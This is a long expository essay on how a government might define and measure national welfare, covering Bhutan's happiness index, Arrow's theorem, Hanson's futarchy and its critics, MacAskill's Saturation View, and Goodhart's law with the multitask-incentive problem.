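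Three of the eight estimates, including the 2 cited in the British Treasury's guidance, would lead parliament to choose C, and the other five would lead it to choose B. If the neutral point is 6.05, the average life under C is below neutral and C's total is negative. The largest survey, of 1,800 people in Brazil, China and Britain, produced estimates of 2.39 and 2.54, which are so close to 2.3 that B wins by less than 2 per cent. It would be reckless to let the neutral point decide between B and C on this evidence.

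More surveys might not settle where the neutral point lies either. Dupret and Plant point out that a neutral point of 5, the middle of the scale, seems natural but implies that extending the life of anyone who would remain below 5 makes things worse. A neutral point of 0 implies that no life can be bad, not even one of constant agony, because nobody can report less than 0. Anything in between avoids both results but is hard to justify on principle. They suggest that people who define wellbeing as life satisfaction might let each person decide their own neutral point, while people who define it as happiness might prefer the middle of a happiness scale. They advise analysts to show how their conclusions change with different neutral points. A ministry that uses the total as evidence can do this, but a polity that defines "better" as a higher total has to pick one.

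Bhutan's index avoids the question of extra people because it reports shares of the population instead of a total. But its survey covers people aged 15 and over, so younger children count only through the households of those who answer. Researchers also assign everyone in a household the same income and housing, which makes a wife with no access to her husband's money look as well off as he does. Animals enter the index mainly through an indicator of wildlife damage to crops.

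### How to add people up

Bhutan's researchers don't average people's scores. They work out what share of the weighted indicators each person has enough of, and call anyone with at least 66 per cent happy. The index is the share of people who are happy, plus the share who are not yet happy multiplied by that second group's average score. In 2022, 48.1 per cent were happy and the rest had an average score of about 58 per cent, which gives

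0.481 + 0.519 × 0.58 ≈ 0.78

Under this formula, each person below the line contributes their own score, and each person above it contributes a full point. Raising somebody from 40 to 60 per cent therefore adds 0.2 of a point, from 65 to 66 per cent adds 0.35, and from 70 to 90 per cent adds nothing. An official who cared only about the index would look for people just under the line.

The designers of the index can move the cut-off for happiness. An earlier version, from 2008, counted people as happy only if they had enough on all 72 indicators, and nobody in Bhutan did. The designers had good reasons to relax this, because an illiterate old woman may live well among relatives who can read to her, and an atheist may live well without praying. But the result depends heavily on the new cut-off. In the 2022 survey, 93.6 per cent of people count as happy with a cut-off of 50 per cent, and 9.5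 per cent with a cut-off of 77 per cent. Ura and co-authors explain that when they drew up the 2010 index, the lowest cut-off would have left only a tenth of the population for policy to concentrate on, so they chose the middle one. That is a sensible way to choose a priority group, but it means that a headline about how many Bhutanese are happy partly reflects how many people the researchers wanted the government to help.

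Both Bhutan's method and a national average start from scores. A democracy might prefer to start from what citizens want, by asking each of them to rank three options, A, B and C, and combining the rankings. Suppose a third of them prefer A to B to C, another third B to C to A, and the rest C to A to B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, with no highest-ranked option for a government to pursue.

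In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem showing that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. In its standard form, there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people. Each person ranks all the options, with ties allowed, and the rankings are consistent, so that anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C. A rule takes everybody's rankings and returns a complete and consistent ranking for society. Arrow asked for a rule that meets four conditions:

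- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives an answer for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, society does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** society's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single person whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever everyone else prefers.

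Arrow proved that no rule meets all four.

Independence is the condition that practical voting rules tend to break. Suppose five ministers give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three of them rank A first, B second and C third, while the other two rank B first, C second and A third. B wins with seven points to A's six. Then those two ministers move C to last place after reading a damning report on it. A now wins with eight points to B's seven, although no minister has changed how they rank A against B.

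Arrow's theorem bears mainly on how to combine people's preferences, and only when the inputs are rankings. A statistician who averages life satisfaction scores avoids it by using more information. The scores indicate how far apart two options are for each person, and the statistician assumes that one person's points count the same as another's. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this assumption is essential, because the impossibility remains if scores can't be compared between people. Averaging therefore avoids Arrow's problem only to the extent that a 6 from one person means the same as a 6 from another.

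Arrow's result also applies to the weighting of components if domains such as health, culture and income take the place of people. A government might know how its options rank in each domain without knowing how to compare a gain in one with a loss in another. Any rule it uses to combine those rankings must then break at least one of Arrow's four conditions. Governing by national income alone breaks the condition against dictatorship, because one domain decides the whole ranking, but satisfies the other three. Bhutan's designers instead fixed thresholds and weights that make a shortage of sleep comparable with a shortage of schooling.

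Like Harsanyi's, the theorem takes the list of people as given, so it can't determine whose lives count. The two million people who exist only under C can't submit a ranking beforehand. The theorem also doesn't help anyone choose a period or a statistical office.

### The period and the office

The table at the start gives results for a single year. Suppose A's higher income comes from felling a forest that will run out after 15 years. A's income per head then falls to 27,000 for good, while B's is 30,000 a year throughout. A is better over 15 years, the two are level over 30, and B is better over 40.

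That comparison gives every year the same weight. Dupret and Plant's formula for the benefits of a longer life multiplies each later year by a discount factor, which they include to reflect deep uncertainty about the future. If parliament discounts income by 3 per cent a year, A, not B, comes out ahead over 40 years, and B wins only over a longer period. At the same rate, a point of satisfaction 50 years from now counts for about a fifth of a point today. Uncertainty is a fair reason to discount the results of a policy that might fail, but a parliament could easily use one rate for every purpose and so give people less weight merely because they live later.

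The preamble to *The Constitution of the Kingdom of Bhutan* (Parliament of Bhutan, 2008) promises to enhance the people's happiness and wellbeing "for all time". The Gross National Happiness Index describes people's circumstances only at the time of each survey. Its designers suggested a survey about every two years, but the Oxford Department of International Development reports values of 0.743 for 2010, 0.756 for 2015 and 0.781 for 2022. Between 2015 and 2022, housing, income and schooling improved while mental health and political participation got worse, a difference that the overall index does not show.

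The Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies, a research centre within the Royal Government, calculates the index and published the latest results in *GNH 2022* (2023). The prime minister launched the results. None of this suggests that anyone tampered with the figures, and the centre publishes its methods in detail. But the same government chooses the thresholds, runs the survey and announces the result, whereas Frey and Gallus recommend an independent agency.

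The index has no constitutional status. Article 9 of the constitution, in the English text of Constitute Project's *Bhutan 2008* (2008), requires the state to "strive to promote those conditions that will enable the pursuit of" Gross National Happiness. It doesn't define the phrase or mention an index. Article 7 lets people go to court to enforce the rights it lists, but Article 9 has no such provision. The drafters did set a numerical target in Article 5, which requires at least 60 per cent of the country's land to remain under forest "for all time".

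Bhutan has made the name of its goal hard to change while leaving the measure easy to change. Researchers cut the number of indicators from 72 to 33 two years after the constitution came into force, which required no amendment. Officials use the index mostly as evidence and partly as a target, for instance in drawing up five-year plans. A mistake in the formula therefore can't bind the country for long, but citizens who object to a threshold have no obvious way to vote on it.

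### Five ways to choose the function

Robin Hanson's futarchy needs a numerical measure of welfare precise enough for people to bet on, and his *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* describes five methods for choosing one. Hanson assumes that somebody has already decided which quantities to measure, such as GDP, population and unemployment, and asks only how to trade them off against each other.

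His own proposal, which he calls the most conservative, is for an elected legislature to keep an explicit formula and edit it by passing bills, as it does with other laws. Everyone can read the current version and knows whom to blame for it. However, majorities that vote on one edit at a time can go round in the kind of circle described above, and then the result depends on who sets the order of the votes.

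The second method is to make citizenships tradeable and add up their market value, along with the value of the country's land and other assets. Hanson compares such a nation to an apartment complex that tries to collect as much net rent as possible. This requires no survey and no debate about weights, and prices are fairly hard to fake. But people's wishes would count in proportion to what they could pay, so a poor citizen's happiness would matter only if it made the country more attractive to buyers. (As a variant, he mentions a measure that is 1 if the nation survives over some very long period and 0 if it does not.)

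Another option is to show randomly chosen citizens two packages of outcomes, such as the first three rows for A and for B, and ask which they prefer. Analysts would then fit a formula that predicts the answers. The questions are concrete and take little effort to answer. But if majority preferences form a circle, the formula will contradict the majority on at least one pair, because it gives each package a single number.

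Hanson's fourth method is much more demanding, because every citizen must submit a complete welfare function, probably with help from an organisation they trust. Officials scale each function to run from 0 to 1 and add them together. By scaling the functions, officials stipulate that nobody's concerns are larger than anybody else's. Scaling also encourages exaggeration, since a citizen who slightly prefers B to A can help B by scoring B at 1 and A at 0.

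The fifth comes from the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who proposed that each citizen report every year, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well their life has gone, with the sum of the reports as the measure. If people gave the same answers as in life-satisfaction surveys, divided by ten, C would win with 6.96 million against 6.5 million for B. Merkle's rule implicitly sets the neutral point at zero, so any additional citizen who reports even 0.01 counts as an improvement.

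When Hanson polled his readers, the legislature was the most popular choice, followed by market value and then the fitted formula. An online poll shows little about what a country would accept, but the preference seems sound. A legislature is the only one of the five that can easily combine debate with voting, and a member who thinks the neutral point is wrong can propose an amendment. Hanson also wants to limit how often the formula changes, because each bet refers to the version in force when traders made it, and frequent changes would leave many kinds of bet in circulation.

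### When the highest total is one life, copied

Suppose parliament adopts a simple total of wellbeing as its measure of the good. Suppose too that one kind of life produces 10 units of wellbeing per unit of resources, and a very different kind produces 9.9. A planner with 1,000 units of resources can produce 10,000 units of wellbeing by creating only the first kind. Each unit of resources used for the second kind lowers that total by 0.1, so the planner maximizes wellbeing by using all the resources for the first kind.

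No government faces this choice today, because nobody can copy a person, and states that imposed uniformity have tended to make people worse off. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks digital minds, if they become possible, could change this, because people could search for the most efficient design and run any number of copies of it. He calls the result the monoculture problem in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026).

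Switching from the total to the average doesn't help. MacAskill starts with a world full of excellent and very different lives, and improves each of them until it is as good as the best. This seems better, since everybody is at least as well off as before. He then replaces all the lives with copies of that best life. The number of people at each level of wellbeing hasn't changed, so any measure that looks only at those levels must rate the two worlds equally. It follows that the world of copies is better than the varied world he started with. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to let something other than levels of wellbeing count.

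MacAskill's proposal is to reduce the value of near-duplicates. He imagines a map of all possible kinds of experience, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own spot and the area around it, but every spot has a maximum brightness, and the value of a world is the brightness of the whole map. (Bad experiences have a separate map, whose brightness he subtracts.)

In his simplified version, the map is a grid of nine squares. If the wellbeing that reaches a square is *x*, the square's value is *x*/(*x* + 1), which can approach 1 but never reach it. Three units bring an empty square to 0.75. Three more raise it only to about 0.86, but would have added 0.75 to another empty square. The wellbeing in a world of copies can reach at most six squares, its own and the five next to it, so the world's total value always stays below 6, while the total for a varied world can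 get arbitrarily close to 9.

The Saturation View would hardly affect the choice between A, B and C. MacAskill wants value to grow almost in proportion to wellbeing until there are enormous numbers of near-copies, and a population of ten or twelve million different people is far from that point. The view also separates good experiences from bad ones, so it needs a neutral point as much as the simple total does. Its benefits come in extreme cases that no statistical office has to deal with. One is a limit on total value, which stops tiny chances of enormous gains from dominating every decision.

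MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view concerns suffering. If suffering also has diminishing weight, then in a world that already contains an astronomical amount of one kind of torment, another trillion victims of it make almost no difference, and one barely pleasant new experience could outweigh them. If suffering has no such limit, a minute chance of a vast amount of it can outweigh a near-certain utopia, so tiny probabilities dominate again. He prefers the first problem because it arises only in very strange circumstances. That is a reason not to worry about it in practice, but in those circumstances the view would still give almost no weight to the trillion victims.

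One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. Another argued that people surrounded by copies of themselves would have dull lives and few interesting relationships, so an accurate count of their wellbeing would already favour variety. The second objection seems right about societies like ours, and it is probably part of why the world of copies sounds so bleak. But it doesn't solve the problem, because a planner could place each copy in its own varied surroundings.

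Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* accepts that MacAskill's verdicts improve on those of the simple total, but argues that no change of formula can help, because a theorist can't work out the best future from outside. Following John Stuart Mill, it argues that people discover which lives are worth living by trying them, and that variety matters because it makes such discoveries possible. Someone who draws the map now has to decide which experiences are similar and how much each region is worth before most of the people who could inform those decisions have lived. MacAskill partly concedes the point about the map, saying that for now its structure is meant to produce plausible verdicts and doesn't rest on independent facts about similarity.

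This objection is stronger against a permanent formula than a provisional one. The essay grants that some futures are much better than others, and a parliament choosing between B and C can't wait for every experiment in living to finish. It can write down its best current measure and amend it as people learn more, as Bhutan's researchers did after finding that, by their formula, nobody in the country was happy. But they could see that something had gone wrong only because they had some idea of happiness apart from it.

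## Futarchy, a design for government by a voted measure

In Robin Hanson's futarchy, elected representatives write the welfare formula and oversee its measurement, and betting markets choose the policies. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007), Hanson assumes that democracies fail largely because they don't use information that somebody already has, that speculative markets are the best general institutions for gathering such information, and that people can tell, after the fact, a rich and happy nation from a poor and miserable one. In *Futarchy*, Hanson calls the scheme ideologically neutral because it could lead to extreme socialism or a minimal state, depending on what voters want and what traders think would achieve it.

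Hanson's evidence for the second assumption comes mostly from forecasting. Betting markets came closer than major opinion polls to the results of American presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, and they beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. But those traders were predicting something that was going to happen anyway, while traders under futarchy would have to compare two possible futures, only one of which would happen.

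### From a bill to a law

Suppose parliament has defined national welfare as a number, W, between 0 and 1, and has told several agencies how to measure it. (One very simple definition Hanson suggests is an average of the square root of GDP over all future years, with later years counting a little less.) Someone then pays a fee to propose a bill allowing taller buildings near railway stations.

An exchange opens two markets in an asset that will pay W dollars once the agencies have declared W, the measure of welfare. The exchange cancels all trades and refunds everyone in the first market if the bill fails, and in the second if it passes. Traders in the first market therefore only need to consider what happens if the bill passes, and the price they settle on is their joint estimate of welfare in that case.

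Say the price is 62 cents in the first market and 60 cents in the second. The bill becomes law, without a vote in parliament, because traders expect welfare to be higher with it. The exchange refunds everyone in the second market. If the agencies eventually declare that W was 0.65, someone who bought at 62 cents makes 3 cents on each asset, and the seller loses 3. If W was 0.57, the buyer loses 5 cents. Since a bet could last for decades, Hanson would pay winners in something that keeps its value, such as shares in a broad index fund.

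The first price has to be "clearly" higher because small differences can arise by chance. In Hanson's example of a cautious rule, the gap must average at least twice the spread between buying and selling prices in each of two consecutive weeks. If that spread were half a cent in both markets, the 2-cent gap would be enough. He also suggests charging $100,000 to propose a bill and paying the proposer ten times that amount if the bill passes.

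Few bills would change a whole nation's welfare by a visible amount. Hanson therefore proposes using the national markets to approve general rules, such as a rule that the government builds any stadium that would improve its region, according to prices in a smaller market.

Nobody finds out what W would have been without the taller buildings. Droughts and booms also affect W, so a trader can be right about the buildings and lose money, or be wrong and make a profit. Traders profit from predicting welfare after each decision, and the government has to hope that good predictions of both outcomes also give a good comparison between them.

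### Why the measure would change slowly

Hanson wants to limit changes to the formula because old bets depend on old versions of it. *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* explains that the assets used for betting stay in circulation until the agencies have measured the last outcome those assets depend on. If each definition covered the next 20 years and parliament amended it every year, the agencies would have to measure welfare in 20 different ways at once. If definitions covered the indefinite future, the agencies could never stop using any of them.

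To get round this, Hanson suggests that parliament could define total welfare as a combination of this year's welfare and total welfare as parliament will define it next year. The agencies would then need only the current formula, but traders would have to predict parliament's amendments as well as the economy.

This entrenchment is fairly weak. Amendments give statisticians more work and clutter the market for traders, but owners of old assets have little reason to oppose them as long as the agencies also keep measuring welfare the old way. Parliament also keeps control of the definition, because Hanson's rules make a bill invalid if it would substantially change how welfare is defined or measured.

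His full design relies on amendments to catch mistakes. Suppose the formula leaves out air quality and somebody proposes a cheap but polluting power station. Another market lets traders bet on welfare as parliament will define it a year later. If they expect parliament to have added air quality by then, the price falls, which blocks the power station. This works only for mistakes that legislators will notice and correct within the year, and it favours any legislator who knows which amendments are coming.

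### A sacred goal and a warning

Hanson later came to worry about cultural drift, in which a society's norms change for the worse because nothing removes the bad changes. According to The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, he reasons that humanity now lives in a monoculture, so there is too little selection between groups with different ways of life, and that falling fertility is one result. He thinks this drift could end in the collapse of civilisation.

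In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, Hanson proposes that a large polity adopt futarchy and give perhaps 30 per cent of the weight in its measure to a sacred long-term goal that a collapse would prevent it from reaching, such as the date when a million people live in space. Peace, income, respect, leisure and similar goods would make up the rest. He expects people to abandon a mundane goal when it requires large sacrifices, but thinks they might suffer proudly for a sacred one.

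The weight determines how much they would have to suffer. Suppose the space goal and the ordinary goods each get a score between 0 and 1, with the space score higher the earlier the goal is met. A policy that raises the space score by 0.1 adds 0.03 to the total, so it would pass unless it lowered the ordinary score by about 0.043 or more. A country might also make this sacrifice and get a million people into space without stopping the drift, for example if its birth rate kept falling.

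Hanson admits that futarchy might not be able to change a culture, since even the best experts have little idea how a government could do so. He wants traders to practise first on markets that link a company's policies and measures of its culture to its share price. By his account, two thirds of corporate programmes for cultural change fail, and average quality stays high only because new firms with good cultures keep appearing.

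Hanson also warns, in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, that a more competent government can move a society faster towards a bad goal. Weak governments left much of life to competition, which drove cultures to adapt. Because a strong government could keep a country running with much less competition, the country's culture might drift further. Places that directed this power towards maladaptive goals would get worse more quickly, while places that chose adaptive goals could recover. Hanson thinks this variety among places would be good in the long run, after a possibly painful transition.

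That reassurance holds only if there are many societies with different goals. Yet in the same essay Hanson expects successful futarchy to produce larger organisations, bigger alliances and perhaps even a world government. If a world government adopted a bad formula, there would be no better-governed neighbour that could overtake it or that it could copy.

### Whether prices show what a policy would cause

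A government choosing a policy needs to know what the policy would cause. A conditional price estimates how things will go in the cases where the policy is adopted, and those cases may be unusual. Suppose traders think a company would do slightly better under a new chief executive, but they have heard that the chair of the board hates the current one enough to wreck the company. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, so traders will expect a low share price in that case, even though replacing him would help. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this general objection in 2015, and the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight made it again a decade later in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*.

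Hanson wants the market to make the decision, which removes the chair and her motives from the process. Dynomight replies with an example about two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads and a 41 per cent chance that it always lands tails. For each coin, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. At the end of the week, the organiser flips the coin whose contracts have the higher price and cancels all bets on the other.

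Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B, because other people may find out before the market closes whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it's heads, the price will shoot up, the flip will go ahead and the trader will win. If it's tails, the price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how a user called Bolton Bailey then ran this market on the betting site Manifold. He arranged for the truth about coin B to be revealed 24 hours before the market closed. Traders bid coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the prices had corrected by the close.

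Dynomight then described a version in which they might not be. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes immediately, and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals the truth about coin B. Until one of these happens, each is equally likely to come first. Let *p* be the chance that coin B always lands heads. If the market closes first with coin B ahead, a contract on it is worth *p* on average. If the truth comes out first, the bet survives only when coin B is good, and then it pays $1. Averaged over the cases where the bet survives, a contract is worth

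(½*p* + ½*p*) / (½ + ½*p*) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

When *p* is 0.59, that is about 74 cents, so if the market closes early, the worse coin is flipped. The error can be much larger than one percentage point. The formula gives more than 60 cents whenever *p* is above about 0.43, so traders could bid the price of a coin with a 45 per cent chance of heads above that of a coin with a 60 per cent chance.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices are badly biased in both versions. He attributes the bias to news that arrives after traders set a price but before the decision, and advises avoiding that sequence. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organiser can run a new market just before each time it could be made, with "wait" as a third option. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also recommends measuring prices over a short, known period and letting insiders trade. He would have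 the government reject about 5 per cent of successful proposals at random, which should give good estimates of outcomes without a policy, but not of outcomes with it.

A short period is hard to reconcile with the cautious rule for deciding when one price is clearly higher. That rule averages prices over two weeks so that a law won't pass just because of noise, and a lot of news about an important bill can arrive in two weeks.

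Dynomight suspects that even a well-timed market would be biased, because the final price reveals new information. A trader who will be committed only if others bid the price above some threshold should allow for what those others must know. One reader answered that this encourages only bids too low to tip the decision, since a trader whose own purchase will put the policy into effect can't count on a refund. Hanson considers serious bias rare and hopes to run laboratory experiments, which could at least show how large it tends to be. Dynomight concludes that governments should treat conditional prices like any other correlation, as evidence to weigh sceptically. A minister could use the prices that way, but futarchy's basic rule gives nobody the discretion to do so.

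### Whether values separate from beliefs

In *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?*, Tyler Cowen (2007) doubts futarchy's division between voting and betting. He doesn't think that values and beliefs separate so easily, and he expects futarchy to succeed only very partially.

Parliament might include forest cover in its measure because people value forests for their own sake, or because legislators believe that trees prevent floods. Hanson would allow it for the first reason. If it is included for the second, he wants courts to strike it out when it is too directly a way of enacting a policy, because traders are supposed to work out what prevents floods. Otherwise a majority that wanted a particular road could give that road's existence a huge weight in the measure, and traders would have to approve it. Hanson's rule would be hard to apply, because most legislators who vote for forests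 probably have both reasons, and a judge would have to decide which one counts.

Hanson imagines legislators starting with GDP and comparing proposed amendments by the choices each version would lead to. They wouldn't need to begin with a theory of value or agree on why they prefer one choice to another, much as they don't when they agree on ordinary laws. This makes the separation of values from beliefs less clean than his slogan suggests, though perhaps clean enough to work.

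The legislature might still write a poor formula for welfare. In a debate that Hanson quotes, the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz compared Hanson's futarchy with predictocracy, a rival scheme that relies on evaluators to judge policies after the fact. He accepted that futarchy's traders would fix some systematic errors that those evaluators might make. But futarchy adds the danger of a bad definition of welfare, and he thought it unclear in advance whether the legislature's errors or the evaluators' would be worse.

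Cowen also thinks democracy matters less for finding the best policy than for letting people express themselves, which keeps up morale and holds a society together. Hanson replies that voters could still express their values. But many people march for or against a particular war or tax, and under futarchy they would have to persuade traders that the war or tax affects W.

### What a majority could do to a minority

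Suppose a majority group earns 80 billion a year and a minority earns 20 billion. A bill would raise the majority's income to 95 billion and cut the minority's to 10 billion. If the measure is total income, the bill passes, because the total rises from 100 billion to 105 billion.

One of Hanson's suggested formulas adds up the square roots of each group's income, so the same loss lowers the sum more when a poorer group bears it. The bill would lower this sum from about 13.4 to 12.9, so it fails. But the legislature chooses the weight for each group. If it halves the minority's weight, the bill raises the sum from about 11.2 to 11.3 and passes again. Hanson acknowledges that different weights could produce either affirmative action or discrimination.

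Hanson proposes two ways to protect basic rights. The formula could give a large negative weight to violations, and courts could reject any policy that breaks a constitutional guarantee. Only the second is a constraint, because traders will still approve a violation if they expect the policy's gains to exceed the penalty in the formula.

Majorities already mistreat minorities in ordinary democracies, and Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he wants to reform how democracy gathers information without changing how it handles values. Still, a minority party in an ordinary parliament can bargain over every bill, trading its votes on one for concessions on another. Under futarchy it could bargain only over the formula, and traders would have no reason to make concessions afterwards.

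Hanson argues that rich people would not gain power by betting more, because they would lose money if they bet without good information, and anyone who pushes a price in the wrong direction gives other traders a profit for pushing it back. He cites laboratory experiments in which manipulators did not make prices less accurate. But Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found in an experiment that managers who suspected manipulation chose worse policies even when there wasn't any. Under futarchy the price would decide the policy whether or not people trusted it, so people with the same suspicion would have to live under laws they thought somebody had bought.

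### What the trials can show

No country has governed itself this way, and the early trials were only advisory. In 1996, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets implied that Bob Dole was a weak candidate against Bill Clinton and that there was always some other Republican who could be expected to win more votes. The Republicans nominated Dole anyway, so nobody could test whether another candidate would have done better. Hanson also helped design the Policy Analysis Market, which would have estimated how American policies might affect the Middle East. It ended in July 2003 after critics called it "terrorism futures", which lends some support to Cowen's point about morale.

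Blockchain projects have gone further by using market prices to decide whether proposals pass. MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, adopted futarchy in late 2023. Traders bet on what its token will be worth if a proposal passes and what it will be worth if the proposal fails. The proposal passes when the first price exceeds the second by a set margin. By January 2026, Hanson was reporting that interest and activity in futarchy had risen sharply.

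Such projects give people a financial reason to look for weaknesses in the mechanism. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can push the "pass" price above the "fail" price without creating matching value for token holders. For example, a proposer might promise to buy tokens at a generous price for a few days only if the proposal passes. The article concludes that futarchy based on a token's price can't yet be both secure and fully automatic, because human reviewers have to screen proposals. A state would need reviewers too, and they would have considerable power over which bills traders saw.

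These experiments can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about manipulation, thin trading and the timing of decisions. They provide much less about government by a voted measure, because their measure is the token's price. Nobody has to debate what the measure should include, and no agency has to calculate it years later. Token holders who dislike the result can also sell, whereas citizens can't leave a country so easily and disagree about what it is for.

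Hanson's plan includes an intermediate step that would test more of the design. A government could publish a formula for its central bank, such as growth minus unemployment minus inflation over the next 40 quarters, and use three markets to decide each week whether to raise interest rates, lower them or leave them alone. Officials would have to measure the outcome, and politicians would have to agree on how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation. But most politicians already want roughly the same few things from monetary policy, so even a successful trial would not show whether a whole country could agree on a formula for everything else.

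## Why pursuing a measure separates it from what it stood for

In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in circulation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each bank tended to target the measure that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. An oil shock and a property crash would have disturbed them anyway, but the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

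Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, proposed "Goodhart's Law" at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. It holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted account of its origin, he calls it a throwaway line that rested on limited evidence. Many people know it better in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's wording is more cautious, because a regularity that tends to collapse may still hold for a while, or in part.

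The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in the 1970s. His law, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" that it monitors. Campbell therefore predicted damage to the activity being measured as well as to the indicator. A police force judged by the share of crimes it solves might distort the statistic by not recording the hard ones, and might also compromise its policing by offering burglars shorter sentences for confessing to extra burglaries.

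### Four ways for the link to break

Goodhart and Campbell observed that a measure tends to separate from what it stood for once people pursue it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that can cause this, and a government that wants to protect a measure needs to know which one it is facing.

The simplest way a measure separates from its goal is through selection on noise. Suppose a health ministry gives each hospital a score that combines real quality and luck, which both follow bell curves of equal width. A hospital that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, 5 points better and 5 points luckier than the others. A ministry that gives a prize to the hospital with this year's best survival rate will probably be disappointed by its results next year. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this. But the ministry has still picked a good hospital,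 and a statistician who knows how much luck matters can discount the score, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest version of the problem to overcome.

A government can also push a measure beyond the range where the correlation held. If hospitals run more efficiently when more of their beds are full, a ministry might push occupancy to 100 per cent and leave no beds free for an epidemic. Sometimes the correlation fails because analysts fitted too simple a rule to the cases they had, and sometimes because the relationship itself changes at the extreme. According to *Embedded Agency*, this kind of failure is harder to anticipate than the error from selecting on noise, because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

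Acting on a symptom is a different mistake. A government that imposes price controls can hold down measured inflation without removing the excess spending that was driving prices up. Even if the old statistics were accurate, prices are no longer a good guide to spending, because the controls stop spending from moving them.

The last mechanism is deliberate gaming. French colonial officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers responded by cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed, as *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts. (A better-known story has people in British India breeding cobras for a similar bounty, but Manheim and Garrabrant are careful to call it "supposed".)

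Discounting high scores corrects for luck, and a trial can show that a ministry is treating a symptom. Neither protects much against people who are still looking for new ways to raise the number.

### When weak rewards work better

People can separate a measure from its purpose without cheating, by doing more of the work that is measured and less of the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that, because of this, it can be best not to reward results at all, even when they are easy to measure.

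One of their illustrations is a teacher whose pupils are tested on basic skills but not on curiosity or creative thinking. Suppose she is willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides her time. The head asks her to spend 25 hours on basic skills and 15 on discussion, and she agrees. The school then adds a small bonus for test scores. Every hour of discussion now costs her part of the bonus, so she moves all 15 hours to test preparation and perhaps works a few extra hours. If an education without discussion is worth nothing, the school would have done better with no bonus than with even a small one.

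Holmstrom and Milgrom proved this for a building contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail nobody can measure. The proof assumes that the unmeasured work is essential, that it competes with the measured work for the contractor's effort, and that the contractor will do some work for a fixed wage. It doesn't assume an aversion to risk, which was the usual explanation for weak incentives.

Their model also covers less extreme cases. If nobody can measure discussion but tests measure basic skills exactly, the best bonus for each extra unit of basic skills is

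bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is the value of that unit, B₂ is the value of a unit of discussion, and d is the amount of discussion it displaces. If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 4 and d is a half, the best bonus is 1, a third of what the basic skills are worth. If teaching children to read makes discussion easier, d is negative and the bonus should be more than 3. So the result supports strong rewards where the measured work helps the unmeasured work. It supports weak ones where they compete, provided that officials care enough to do some of the unmeasured work without a reward.

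Fast-food chains seem to have behaved much as the model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. A franchisee who let the restaurant run down would lose the value of the business, but a manager would not. Public officials are more like the managers, since they don't own the school system or the courts' reputation for fairness.

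Another remedy, which Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong rewards for the measured tasks don't draw effort away from the others. A state could judge its passport office by how many days it takes to issue a passport and pay its child-protection officers a salary.

### How much a neglected good costs

How much a society loses this way depends on whether one good can replace another. Suppose a society divides 100 units of resources between a good *x*, which it measures, and a good *y*, which it doesn't. Value could be the sum of their square roots, √x + √y, or the square root of their product, √(xy).

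| x | y | √x + √y | √(xy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 40 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.0 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The official measure doubles between the top row and the bottom one. The society loses nothing if value is x + y, 29 per cent of its value if value is the sum of the square roots, and everything if value depends on the product. Parks and swimming pools are probably closer to the sum of the square roots, because a town with plenty of one can manage without the other. Police and courts are closer to the product, because arrests are worth little without fair trials. If the product included more goods, neglecting any one of them entirely would still eliminate all the value.

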